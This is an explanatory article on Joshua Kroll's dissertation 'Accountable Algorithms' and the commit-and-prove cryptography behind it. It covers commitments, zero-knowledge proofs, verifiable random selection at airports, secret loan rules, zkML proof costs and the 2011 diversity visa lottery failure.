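# Joshua Kroll's dissertation "Accountable Algorithms" and its cryptographic protocols

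## Checking a decision without seeing the rule

An accountable algorithm is a decision procedure whose individual results outsiders can check afterwards, even when part of the rule or the data stays secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out the idea in 2012, and his student Joshua Kroll used the term as the title of the doctoral dissertation he defended there in 2015. Both had in mind software that agencies and companies use to make decisions about people, such as who gets a visa, which tax returns to examine, and which travellers to search further. Kroll's methods use cryptography to let an agency or company prove that it followed its announced procedure without making public the rule or the personal data in a case.

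Suppose an airport announces that it searches a random 5% of passengers, and an officer pulls one woman aside and tells her that the computer chose her. Even if she read the rule, she couldn't tell whether she was picked at random or somebody ordered the search because of her surname. A taxpayer who opens an audit letter is in the same position. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the law review article that followed the dissertation, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) describe such a person as wondering "was I really chosen by the rule", or did some bureaucrat act on a whim?

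### Transparency and accountability

Felten explained the problem in two posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), on 12 and 13 September 2012. Electronic voting had led him to the problem, but he used airport searches as a simpler example. The first post, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, distinguishes two kinds of openness. An algorithm is transparent if the public knows what it is. Its execution is accountable if the public can check that officials ran it correctly in a particular case. If the rule is public, uses no randomness and has known inputs, anyone can check the result by running the rule again. Checking is harder when the rule involves chance or depends on a legitimate secret, such as a list of passengers whom officers always search. The second post, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), works through a method of random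 selection that a traveller can verify the day after her flight.

One reader asked why somebody who distrusts the agency's algorithm would trust its accountability mechanism. Felten replied that any member of the public must be able to run the check, and that any other member must be able to confirm an accusation of cheating. Not everyone has to check. If an agency breaks its rule to the disadvantage of 100 people, and each of them independently has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. This calculation doesn't apply when the agency breaks the rule in someone's favour because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, a system of individuals auditing their own cases is poor at catching departures that benefit the individual.

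The US Department of Homeland Security closed Quiet Skies, an airport watchlist programme, in June 2025. The department alleged that officials had used it against political opponents and to benefit allies (Bielby 2025, *DHS terminates Quiet Skies watchlist program*). The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee called this a lie (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats 2025, *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics*). A senator's husband went onto the list in 2023 and came off it after she spoke to the head of the screening agency, according to an official cited in The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program*. Her spokesperson said she had not known that the programme was monitoring him. Felten had sketched a way to handle such special treatment in a reply under his first Princeton CITP post. Police could still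 ask for a particular person to be searched, but the system would accept only a recorded request, so anyone investigating a claim of retaliation would find either a record or evidence that none existed.

Kroll developed the idea into a thesis. *Joshua Kroll will present his FPO* (Gotsis, 2015) announced Kroll's defence for 21 August 2015, with Felten as adviser and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University among the readers. Kroll and Felten then wrote the 2017 article for the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* with Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas, Joel Reidenberg, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, a group that spanned computer science and law. The article credits the dissertation with the cryptographic approach and presents that approach to lawyers, who had usually responded to secret software by demanding its disclosure.

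### The case against relying on disclosure

The seven authors argue that disclosure often does harm, and that even where it does none it leaves the traveller's question open.

The first harm Kroll and colleagues discuss is gaming. A tax agency looks for features of a return that went with evasion in past audits. Once evaders know these features, they can avoid them, and the features stop predicting evasion. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe the same problem for regulators in general, who must disclose their algorithmic tools to satisfy transparency rules but risk making the tools easy to circumvent. The seriousness of the problem depends on the feature. Kroll and colleagues concede in a footnote that people game the signals that are easy to alter, and that a feature such as annual income is much harder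 to fake. The concern about gaming therefore applies more often to parts of a rule than to the whole rule.

Privacy is a stronger reason for secrecy. Showing why a lender refused an applicant requires disclosing her financial records, and statutes restrict the release of medical and financial records even when the public has an interest in the rule. The result alone can be sensitive, since a tax audit hints at what is in the return. "Accountable Algorithms" also lists trade secrets, such as a lender's underwriting formula. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because it protects the company's income without improving the decision.

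Even if none of these harms applied and the agency published its source code, the traveller still would not know whether the airport ran that code on her. In American elections, for example, officials in many jurisdictions had to use certified voting software but installed later, uncertified versions. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) observed in *Accountable Algorithms*, a short summary for a conference at Yale, that a computer can run any program and that it is very hard to tell from outside which one ran on a given occasion. Logs do not prove which program ran, because whoever controls the machine can rewrite them.

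Published code is also hard to read. The Heartbleed flaw remained for two years in open-source software that protected much of the internet's traffic, even though anyone could inspect the code. Automated checking has a mathematical limit, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. Machine learning adds another difficulty, since the source code contains the method of learning while the rule itself comes from the data.

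Randomness makes a decision harder to check. A lottery program might assign each entrant a random number and let the lowest numbers win. Even if the code is public and fair, a second run gives different winners, so nobody can reproduce the first. Any outcome that the program could have produced looks valid. The 2017 article gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. A decision based on tails is unlikely, but no one can show that it was improper. An operator can also rerun the program until it picks winners they like, and a computer can make millions of attempts in minutes.

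A disclosed rule may also no longer be in use by the time an analyst has read it. Engineers constantly revise search rankings and spam filters to counter people who try to beat them, and some learning systems update themselves after every decision.

This argument shows that disclosure is not enough, but it does not show that disclosure is useless, and "Accountable Algorithms" does not claim that it is. "Accountable Algorithms" supports transparency that system designers have made more effective, and would let or require an agency to publish whatever it safely can. The general public can debate the merits of a rule only if it is published.

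### Procedural regularity

The 2017 article calls the property the traveller wants to verify "procedural regularity". It means that the decision-maker decided every case under the same rule, fixed in advance and applied consistently. Kroll and colleagues break this into four conditions.

- The decision-maker used the same rule for each decision.
- It specified the rule in full, and reliably recorded its choice, before it knew the particular people whom the rule would judge.
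- Anyone with the specified rule and the inputs of a case can reproduce the decision.
- If a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

The second condition is there because a rule can target somebody without naming her. Extra weight for one postal code, one gender and one birth month may be enough to pick out a single taxpayer. A corrupt agency with a victim already in mind could guess what her return would contain, write the audit rule to fit, and then apply it consistently to everybody. The fourth condition prevents the lottery operator from rerunning the draw.

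"Accountable Algorithms" traces the requirement to the American constitutional principle of due process, under which the Supreme Court has expected rules to be general since the nineteenth century. It also states that a bad policy can satisfy all four conditions. It starts with this requirement because asking whether a rule discriminates is pointless until an overseer knows which rule produced the decision.

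### Review after the fact

Engineers normally get assurance about software by writing a specification, a complete statement of what the program must do, and then proving or testing that the program meets it. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a talk hosted by Microsoft, Kroll argued that this model suits public oversight badly because the specification may not exist. Legislators often leave laws vague on purpose. Sometimes a majority will vote for a general phrase but not for any particular reading of it. Sometimes drafters expect cases they can't foresee, or don't know which solution will work and want agencies to experiment. Courts then fill in the meaning one dispute at a time, after somebody has acted, so a programmer will never have a full specification of "fair" to work from.

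Kroll therefore designs for the case where someone disputes a decision. His dissertation, as the 2017 article reports it, treats the oversight body as an oracle that can be consulted only rarely. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions the program cannot compute the answers to. Here the oracle is a court or regulator, and it decides whether the algorithm is acceptable. A court will look at only a handful of decisions out of millions, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, so the system has to produce evidence for every decision when it makes it, in a form that the decision-maker cannot alter later. Outsiders can then check that the rule gave a particular result without going to court, but whether the rule itself is acceptable is still for the court or regulator to judge.

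Reviews may well be rare. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the US tax agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

Felten pointed out in 2012 that the approach detects wrong choices but does not prevent them. The traveller learns that her search was improper only the next day, after it has happened. Another problem arises when the law is vague. The software has to embody some reading of the law and applies it to everyone for as long as the software runs, though a programmer with no expertise in the policy may have chosen that reading. Kroll and colleagues suggest that agencies publish guidance for developers and give software an expiry date that forces a review, though they admit that such dates do not always lead to real reconsideration.

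### Commitments, proofs and pseudorandom functions

To leave evidence that is both secret and unalterable, the decision-maker uses a commitment, which Felten compared to a sealed envelope in public view. Let m be the secret, for example the source code of the rule, and let r be a fresh random value. The decision-maker computes

c = Com(m; r)

and publishes c. The function Com is public. Later the decision-maker can reveal the pair (m, r), called the opening, and anyone can recompute Com(m; r) and compare it with c. A secure commitment has two properties.

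Hiding means that c reveals nothing useful about m. More exactly, suppose an adversary chooses two messages of equal length and receives a commitment to one of them, picked by a coin toss. No efficient algorithm can then guess which message was picked with probability noticeably better than one half.

Binding means that no efficient algorithm can find two openings (m, r) and (m′, r′), with m different from m′, that give the same c, so the decision-maker cannot later replace the m it committed to with a different one.

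A common construction feeds r and m together into a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, c. Without the random value r, if m could only be "search" or "no search", anyone could hash both and see which one matched c. Mixing in 256 random bits makes that attack infeasible. Other files with the same c must exist, since c is so much shorter than the file, but the commitment is binding because nobody can find one with any feasible amount of computing.

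A commitment does not stop its maker from sealing nonsense, or from "losing" the opening when a court asks for it. Kroll and colleagues note that a court could then assume the worst, as it may with a litigant who destroys evidence. They would rather avoid the situation, and for that they turn to the zero-knowledge proof, by which a prover convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A seller could prove in this way that she paid the right tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. The definition has three parts:

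- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the checker accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover makes the checker accept with only a negligible chance.
- Zero knowledge: whatever the checker sees, he could have generated by himself, without the secret, in a form that no efficient algorithm can tell from the real exchange.

In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a protocol in which a prover convinces a checker that a certain map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, without showing him the colouring she knows. She shuffles the three colours at random, so that all the red regions may become blue, for example, and commits to the colour of each region separately. The checker names one border. The prover opens the commitments for the two regions on either side of it,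 and he confirms that they hold two different colours from the permitted three. They then repeat the process with a new shuffle and new commitments.

An honest prover passes every round. If no valid colouring exists, at least one border is bad in every round, and binding prevents the prover from changing it after the checker has chosen. On a map with 20 borders, she therefore passes one round with probability at most 19/20, and 400 rounds with probability at most about one in 800 million. In each round the checker sees only two different random colours, which he could have picked at random himself, and hiding keeps the rest of the map secret.

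Any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly can be turned into a colouring problem of this kind, including "this secret rule, applied to this secret input, gives this result". Practical systems use much faster proofs. When the statement concerns commitments, these systems also need a stronger form of soundness, which guarantees that the prover knows an opening, because the existence of an opening may prove nothing.

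Decisions that involve chance can also use a pseudorandom function F(k, x), which takes a secret key k and an input x. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the function's outputs from random values, even when given outputs for many inputs of its choosing. Anyone with the key can recompute every output exactly, so a traveller in Felten's scheme can repeat the airport's random choice once the key is public.

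## Proving that a secret rule was applied to every case

In his talk at Microsoft, Kroll called his method a "zero-knowledge commit-and-prove protocol". The commitments fix the rule and the facts of each case, and the proof shows that the rule gives the result. Suppose a bank wants to keep its lending rule f secret. The protocol runs like this:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the bank publishes A = Com(f; r), a commitment to the rule.
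2. An applicant hands in her details x. The bank computes the result y = f(x) and publishes B = Com(x; s) and C = Com(y; t).
3. The bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it knows openings of A, B and C for which y = f(x).
4. The bank tells the applicant her result and gives her s and t, so that she can open B and C but not A.
5. Anyone can check the proof, and can check that A is the same string in every case.

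Kroll and colleagues explain the three commitments and the proof to lawyers in these terms. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) includes the fourth step in its analysis of the dissertation's fifth chapter, with a tax authority in place of the bank.

Comparing the A strings shows that everybody got the same rule, because commitments are binding and the bank cannot open one string as two different rules. The bank has to reuse the same string, since committing to the same rule with a fresh random value would produce a different one. If the bank revises its rule, it must publish a new A, and everyone can see when the new rule took effect.

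The proof also has to convince people who were not there when the bank made it. In the map-colouring protocol, a checker picks a border in each round, and someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the prover and checker had agreed on the borders beforehand. A non-interactive proof solves this by computing the checker's choices from a hash of the prover's commitments, so the prover can't choose convenient borders. According to Künnemann and colleagues, Kroll's implementation used zk-SNARKs, a family of non-interactive proofs that are short and quick to check.

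### What the bank could still try

If the bank published only the commitments, outsiders couldn't tell whether the three strings were related or whether the bank could open them. The proof shows that they are related and that the bank can open them, since the bank can't produce it without knowing valid openings. The bank could still delete its files afterwards, but it could no longer claim that it never had them.

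The bank could also cheat by showing one commitment to applicants in the north and another to applicants in the south. Every proof would verify, and each group would see a constant A, so applicants would notice only if the two groups compared their values of A. To prevent this, everyone must see the same log, and nobody must be able to alter or remove an entry. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, which also establishes the date. Künnemann and colleagues assume an append-only public log, such as a blockchain. Neither approach reveals a decision that the bank never logged, so applicants have to look for their own cases.

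Some zk-SNARKs need a setup in which somebody uses secret random numbers to compute public parameters and then destroys the secrets. Anyone who keeps the secrets can prove false statements without detection, so a bank that ran its own setup could "prove" that it had followed any rule it liked. To prevent this, many parties can each contribute a secret. A forger would then need all the secrets, so one participant who destroys theirs is enough to protect the setup. For *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues could use an existing setup with more than 75 participants. They also mention proofs that need no trusted setup.

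### A loan decision

Suppose the bank's secret rule approves a loan if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 50, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 48 and a debt of 12 scores 96 − 36 = 60, so the bank approves her loan. Another applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 11, scores 80 − 33 = 47, so the bank refuses him.

To prove the approval, the bank has to turn "at least 50" into equations. Proof systems of this kind calculate modulo a very large prime number p, so −3 and p − 3 are the same number and "at least" has no direct meaning. The usual solution is to show that the difference d = score − 50 fits into, say, ten binary digits and so lies between 0 and 1,023. The bank proves that each digit b satisfies b × (b − 1) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1, and that the digits together represent d. The first applicant's d is 10, or 1010 in binary. The second applicant's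 d is −3, which the system treats as p − 3, far too large for ten digits. The bank therefore can't prove that he qualified, but it can prove the refusal by showing in the same way that −d − 1, which is 2 in his case, lies between 0 and 1,023.

The numbers 2, 3 and 50 stay hidden because they enter the equations as committed values. The form of the rule, a weighted score compared with a threshold, is public in this design. Künnemann and colleagues' model of the dissertation's protocol has a similar division between public and secret parts. The secret part is a policy, such as the income above which a tax return gets extra scrutiny. A bank that wanted to hide the form too could commit to the rule as a program and prove that a general-purpose processor ran it correctly, but this would take more computation. No proof system can stop applicants from pooling what they know about their own figures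 and results, and if enough of them do, they can work out roughly where the line runs.

If a clerk enters the second applicant's debt as 9 instead of 11, the applicant's score becomes 80 − 27 = 53, the bank approves the loan, and the proof verifies. The proof is valid because B is a commitment to an income of 40 and a debt of 9, and the rule approves those figures. It covers only the computation, so it can't show whether the applicant actually owes 9 or 11.

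The applicant can open B and see the 9, but he has his loan and no reason to complain. By contrast, if the clerk enters the first applicant's debt as 16 instead of 12, her score drops to 48 and the bank refuses her. She opens B, finds the wrong figure and objects.

The bank might answer that she wrote 16 on the form. The original protocol handled such disputes badly. Kroll's informal analysis considered only how to hold the authority to account, and later work found that anyone could falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Künnemann and colleagues fixed this by having the applicant make and sign her own commitment to her details, while the authority signs its reply. A journalist or a court can then compare the signed messages with the log. A theorem-proving tool verified that the repaired protocol identifies whichever side cheated, taking about 97 minutes for one version of the repair and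 34 for another. The authority can still stall the process, however. The judge in their model also sometimes needs an outside source to establish whether the result was correct, because a result can be right even when the log is corrupt.

A signature shows what the applicant sent, but what he sent may be false. If he understates his debt and the bank believes him, both sides' records agree. To catch that, the bank needs a figure from somebody else, such as one signed by a credit bureau. The proof could include a check of the bureau's signature without revealing the debt, and the public would then rely on the bureau.

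### Tests on a rule that stays secret

The proof can cover any computation on the committed values, so it can include a test that the public has chosen. For example, Kroll and colleagues describe showing that a credit score would have been the same with the applicant's gender reversed. Let x′ be identical to x except for the entry for gender. The bank proves that f(x′) = f(x), using the rule inside A and the details inside B. The public can read the test without seeing the rule. The article also mentions proofs about the rule itself, such as a proof that it uses certain inputs only for certain purposes.

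The bank's rule passes the gender test trivially, because it doesn't use gender. Suppose the bank adds a clause that deducts 15 points for an employment gap of more than six months. A woman with an income of 48, a debt of 12 and such a gap scores 45, and the bank refuses her. Her score would still be 45 if the form listed her as a man, so the rule still passes. But if more women than men have such gaps, the rule will refuse more women than men with the same income and debt. The test shows only that the rule doesn't respond to the gender field. Fairness depends on what the other fields stand for, and on whether employment gaps help predict repayment.

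A test that compares groups would detect the difference, and a proof can cover such a test too, but somebody has to choose the measure. In the abstract for his talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, Kroll proposed extending the logs to show that a model satisfies particular statistical definitions of fairness, ignores certain sensitive inputs, or was trained on particular data. He also warned that such definitions can conflict with one another and that people may not recognise them as fairness.

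Testing each logged case also doesn't show how the rule would treat people who haven't applied yet. Model checking aims to provide that broader guarantee by searching a system's possible behaviours for violations of a stated property. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents the first way to do this while keeping the system confidential. One question it leaves open is how much a public specification reveals about the secret system.

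### A bad rule, consistently applied

The protocol doesn't stop a bank from committing to a cruel or stupid rule and applying it to everyone, and a stream of valid proofs might even make such a rule look respectable. Kroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that the protocol makes the rule easier to challenge. A court can order the bank to open A, under a protective order if necessary, and be sure that it is reading the rule that decided the case. If a regulator has to approve rules in advance, applicants can verify afterwards that the bank used the approved one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) similarly provides for commitments to AI models that a regulator can have opened, or that users can check outputs against by zero-knowledge proof.

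The reply works if there is a court or regulator that is willing to look and has a standard to judge by. Kroll took up that side of the problem later in *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), which treats accountability as a relationship in which one party must answer to another, who can attach consequences to the answer. The chapter separates whether a system follows its rules from whether those rules are the right ones. In credit scoring, one of its examples, an overseer may ask whether the score predicts default, whether it works properly in the hands of loan officers and applicants, or whether lending as a whole puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. A commit-and-prove log helps with all of these questions by preserving a record of what the system did, but that record isn't enough to answer any of them.

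The chapter opens with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996. The software had tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it, in a routine that the rocket no longer needed after liftoff. The inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, each of whom had attended to their own part of the project. A proof that the computer had run the intended code would not have explained why nobody had questioned that routine.

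Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from this wider view. They borrow from English administrative law, under which courts review how an authority reached a decision. They ask organisations to keep records of the whole process: why they commissioned a system, how they chose the training data and tested the model, how staff used its output, and what happened to the people concerned. They argue that problems often begin outside the model, in the system's purpose or its users' assumptions. They also warn against recording everything, since too many documents can obscure the useful information.

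Their approach is more useful for the loan with the false debt. A record of who entered the 9, and from which document, would explain the error, while the cryptographic log only preserves it. Similarly, a reviewer would want to see who proposed the clause on employment gaps and on what evidence. But ordinary records depend on the honesty of the people who keep them, and a bank that expects a lawsuit can rewrite its minutes. Kroll's protocol was designed for a dishonest record-keeper. The two approaches are easy to combine, because a bank can publish commitments to its minutes and test reports as readily as to its rule. It could still write false minutes, but it could not change them after the dispute began.

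### What the proofs cost

According to a footnote in the 2017 article, the methods can be inefficient for certain applications. Slides from the 2015 Scaling Bitcoin workshop, held when Kroll was finishing the dissertation, give proving times for a computation of 470,000 gates, the elementary operations into which a proof system breaks a program. The software package Pinocchio needed 1,242 seconds to make a proof, and another package, libsnark, needed 33. The bank's rule takes only a few dozen gates, and most of the work would be recomputing the commitments inside the proof. Proving time was therefore not a serious obstacle for simple scoring rules, even in 2015.

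Neural networks were harder to audit this way because a single decision can take millions or billions of multiplications. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite the dissertation as an early proposal for zero-knowledge audits and note that the earlier proposals did not extend to deep networks. In their system, ZKAudit, a developer commits to the training data and the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and proves that training on the data produced those weights. An auditor can then choose any function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the result with a proof.

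Proving one training step on one image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. An audit that estimated a film's position in a recommender's ranking, to see whether the system was suppressing it, cost $0.42 for a 5% margin of error and $10.59 for a 1% margin. Searching for copyrighted pictures in a training set of 1,020 images cost $108. Measuring how recommendations would change under different inputs or settings cost $8,456, because the developer had to train the model twice.

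ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture. It also does not protect against manipulated training data, which is the same problem as the false debt on a larger scale. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that passes a certified audit can still behave differently in deployment.

By 2026 researchers were proving that language models' computations had been done correctly. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the model into layers and proves the parts of each layer separately. Each layer has two main parts. One took about 6.3 seconds to prove at every width tested, up to 768 values per token (a word fragment). The other, attention, relates tokens to one another and took longer to prove as the model grew. Each proof was under 4 kilobytes.

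*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) covers much larger models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and aims to prove how a developer trained a model. On a text of 512 tokens, proving the operations it covers took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 for the largest, about eight times as long for a model 104 times as big. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or roughly half an hour for the largest model, but a developer can reuse the commitment until the weights change.

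A bank can wait a few minutes for a proof about a loan, but a chat service has to answer in seconds, so some researchers have given up part of the secrecy for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing zero-knowledge system, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, and the user checks the proof in about 12 milliseconds. Each proof must reveal the values and weights along a path through the network. A user who only wants to know that a company ran the promised model may accept this, but a lender with a secret rule would reveal part of it with every proof.

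## Random choices that nobody can steer

A commit-and-prove log shows that a lottery's rule gives the announced result for the committed inputs. One of those inputs is a random number, and the operator may have chosen it. If an official's niece wins and he says it was chance, the log can't show whether he is right.

Suppose the niece wins a fair draw with probability p = 0.01. If the operator can secretly draw k times and publish the draw he prefers, she wins with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. To prevent this, the random number has to come from a source the operator can't control, and he has to use the first number drawn.

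### The airport method

Felten's second Princeton CITP post shows how an airport could meet both conditions while searching 5% of travellers.

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q.
3. The agency adds the two to get the day's key, K = R + Q, and starts again from zero if the sum passes the top of the range.
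4. When a traveller named N arrives, an officer computes S(K, N). S is a public selection function that gives "yes" for about 5% of names, and "yes" means a search.
5. In the evening the agency opens its commitment to R. Anyone can now work out K and repeat the calculation for her own name.

S can be a pseudorandom function with a cut-off. For example, it might turn K and N into a number from 0 to 9,999 and return "yes" if that number is below 500.

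Suppose keys run from 0 to 999, the agency commits to R = 417, and the dice give Q = 806. The sum is 1,223, so K = 223. If the agency had wanted K = 500 because that key selects a particular woman, it would have needed R = 694, but it had already committed to 417. Whatever R it picks, the dice make all 1,000 keys equally likely, so the draw is fair even if R isn't random. R must still be hard to guess, because a traveller who knew it could add Q and find out in the morning whether to expect a search.

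A real key must be far longer, because somebody who watches the queue and knows a few travellers' names could test all 1,000 keys against what he sees. Each time he sees a traveller searched, he can rule out about 95% of the wrong keys. Three searches usually leave only the right key, and he can then predict who will be searched for the rest of the day. A key of 256 random bits has about 10^77 possible values, too many to test.

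If the agency refuses to open R, nobody can check that day's searches, but the refusal is public and a court can assume that the agency cheated. Officials can cheat less obviously by abandoning a draw. Once the dice have landed, they know K and can see whether it selects the woman they want to search. If it doesn't, they can claim that a die fell off the table and start again. At a 5% search rate, 14 attempts give them a better than even chance of selecting her. The rules therefore have to make the first roll count and treat an abandoned draw as a violation.

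The method doesn't protect against an insider who leaks K during the day. The insider can tell a smuggler which of several couriers will get through, and the evening check will show nothing wrong, because the officers followed the rule in every case. One of Felten's readers suggested a variant that is less vulnerable to leaks. The agency seals a number each day, every traveller rolls a die at the checkpoint, and a match means a search. An insider who knows the sealed number still can't predict the roll. Felten agreed that this solved the airport problem, but he was looking for methods that also worked for many other decisions, and he wanted travellers who didn't care about verification to notice no change at the checkpoint.

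Travellers can also probe the system. Two people called John Smith get the same answer, so the first can go through empty-handed, and the second can follow with the contraband if nobody searches the first. Felten replied that N should be unique and outside the traveller's control, for example a name combined with a driving licence number. One person could still make a trial run, so Felten suggested either adding the time to the calculation or always searching people who had already been through that day. His readers saw that a dishonest agency could exploit both remedies. An officer could falsely claim that a woman had been through before, or could delay her until the calculation gave a "yes". If the answer changes every second, an officer who knows K and can choose among ten seconds can raise her chance of being searched from 5% to 40%.

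### A secret list of people to search

An agency may also keep a secret list of people it always searches. Felten proposed committing to the list with a Merkle tree, which commits to many entries at once and lets its maker open a single entry.

A tree with eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, has one slot for each possible traveller. Every slot contains "listed" or "not listed" together with a fresh random value. The agency hashes each slot, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. It publishes the root. To open slot 5, it gives traveller 5 the contents of her slot and three hashes: that of slot 4, the combined hash of slots 6 and 7, and the combined hash of slots 0 to 3. She recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The agency can't show her a false entry unless it can find two inputs with the same hash, and the random values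 stop her from learning what the other slots contain. A tree with a billion slots needs only about 30 hashes per traveller.

Opening her slot tells the traveller whether she is on the list, which the agency may want to hide. Opening R would reveal it too, because if officers searched her and S(K, N) gives "no", she must be listed. In his first Princeton CITP post, Felten wanted her to be able to confirm that the search was correct without learning the reason for it. The agency would have to keep R and K secret permanently. Instead of the evening opening, it would give her a zero-knowledge proof that either her slot is marked "listed" or the function selected her.

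As Felten conceded, an adversary could still work out within a few trials whether he is listed. A single trip without a search shows that a traveller isn't listed, while an unlisted traveller has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being searched three times in a row. The agency can make the inference harder by searching listed people less often. If it searches them half the time, one trip without a search only roughly halves the odds that a traveller is listed, but listed people then go unsearched on half their trips.

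### Seeds and public randomness

The airport's key is a seed, a short random value from which a program computes all its random choices. Kroll and colleagues recommend rewriting any program that uses chance to use a seed, because an auditor who has the seed can repeat the run exactly. The seed determines every outcome, so its source matters a great deal. The article cites an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used information from it to buy winning tickets.

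Every public source of randomness has weaknesses. Someone can weight dice, or freeze some of a lottery's ping-pong balls and pick out the cold ones. Even an honest draw can be unfair. The American draft lottery of 1969 treated some birth months worse than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a "beacon" that publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust it because NIST had earlier standardised a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door.

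Another solution is for people who distrust one another to contribute a number each. If everyone commits to a number before anyone reveals theirs, the combined value is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. But whoever reveals last knows the others' numbers, so he can work out the result and, if he dislikes it, withhold his number to force a different outcome. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) describes two remedies. One is a deposit that a participant loses by withholding. The other is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that nobody can speed up much, so the last participant has to decide whether to reveal his number before he can know the result.

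Kroll and colleagues prefer to combine a value from a trusted third party, a value the decision-maker committed to in advance, and an identifier for each case that the decision-maker can't change.

The identifier is included because a fair seed alone doesn't prevent manipulation. In a footnote that cites Kroll's dissertation for the details, the article warns that a decision-maker can get the results he wants by changing the order of the cases. Suppose the seed produces the sequence "no, no, yes, no". An officer who knows the sequence can put the traveller he dislikes third in the queue. Repeating the run won't reveal this, because it will give the same answers. The decision-maker can prevent the problem by committing to the order before the seed exists. Felten's selection function avoids it because its answer depends on the traveller's name, not her place in the queue.

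Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) address a similar attack on audits in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*. A company vouches for a private dataset by disclosing a random sample. It can prepare several commitments to the same data, for example by reordering the items, and each commitment leads to a different sample. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100, one draw misses all the bad items with probability 0.35. If the company can choose among five draws, the probability that at least one misses them all is 0.88.

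Their protocol uses drand, a beacon run by a network of separate operators, which publishes a value every three seconds. The company registers its commitment with several independent servers under a name agreed with the auditor, and a beacon value generated after registration determines the sample. Each honest server accepts only one commitment per name. After the draw, the auditor retrieves the commitments directly from the servers, so the company can't drop an unwelcome result and blame a technical fault. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and too few beacon operators collude to control the value. However, a genuine fault at one server also causes the audit to fail.

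### The diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these ideas to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers up to 55,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department groups applicants by country of birth into six regions and puts each region's applicants in random order. A formula based on recent immigration determines how many applicants to take from the top of each list. Officials then screen the selected applicants before issuing visas.

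Some applicants suspect that the US government picks its friends as winners. This suspicion can endanger the winners, since people at home may treat a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. The government therefore has to convince people who never entered the draw that it was fair.

In 2011 the draw failed without any sign of favouritism. The inspector general's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011) traces the failure to a November 2010 decision to replace a commercial statistics package that had worked for years. A contractor wrote a new program, and a coding error made its ordering non-random. It selected "98 percent of the applicants from the first two dates" of the entry period, and several members of the same families. The tests had checked only that the regional limits and the total were correct. Meanwhile another contractor,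 unaware of the new program, was preparing to run the old one. According to the State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the results were void, and the department would draw again from the original entries. Some people who had lost their places sued, and a court dismissed the case that July.

In Kroll and colleagues' redesign, the department would publish a commitment to its software long before the draw, and a commitment to all the applications. The seed would combine a value the department had fixed in advance, data from each application, and numbers from a public ceremony or from independent organisations. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the committed software, run on the committed applications, gave the announced results. The ceremony must come after the department commits to the applications, because otherwise officials could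 alter entries until the applicants they favoured won.

The proof alone would not have prevented the 2011 failure, because it would have shown only that the department ran the faulty program correctly. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the code does what the statute requires. Since the selection rule is already public, the department could also publish the code and let outsiders look for mistakes.

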